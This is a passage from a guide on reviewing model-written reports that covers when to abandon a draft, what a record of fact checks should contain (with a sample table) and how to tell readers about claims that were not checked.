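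Some drafts aren't worth repairing. Checking all forty claims takes more than three hours, and corrections take longer. If the random sample suggests that a fifth of the claims are wrong, or if the main conclusion has failed its check, a person who knows the subject could probably write the text from good sources in the same time. The same is true when most checks end in "not found", because the reviewer would be searching for evidence that may never have existed.

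### Recording what was checked

A record of checks should let somebody else see what the reviewer did and what she left undone. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the American standard on audit records, asks for enough detail that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work could understand it. The record has to identify the items examined and how the auditor selected them, who did the work and when, and any significant evidence against the final conclusion. For a model-written report, half a page is enough:

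| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | Valley guide, draft 3, 40 claims listed; list compared with the text |
| Counted as an error | Any wrong detail, or a claim broader than its source |
| Checked for importance | Claims 4, 9, 22 and 31: one misquotation, cut |
| Checked because flagged | All 8 flagged claims: three wrong, corrected and rechecked |
| Checked at random | 6 of the other 28, chosen by random number: none wrong |
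| Not checked | 22 claims, marked in the list |
| Evidence against the text | A 1936 newspaper gives a different reopening date; county minutes preferred |
| Reviewer and date | Initials and the day of the last check |

Checkers have to report the numbers for each group separately. "We checked 18 of 40 claims and corrected the errors" is true of this example, but it hides that only six of the checks provide evidence about the 22 claims nobody examined. Those six checks, from a group of 28, found no errors, but the 22 unexamined claims could still contain nine.

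The record should also include the original wording of each corrected claim and the date of the change. The paper whose own check failed five of its fifteen claims has a public list of this kind, with an exact quotation and location for each sourced claim. Its authors can't publish until every entry is complete. The final list has 26 claims, one of which is labeled as the authors' own illustrative arithmetic, with no source.

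If the text goes out with unchecked claims, its readers need a shorter version of the record. One sentence is enough, such as "A reviewer checked 18 of the 40 factual claims in this guide, including all quotations, against independent sources but did not check the other 22."
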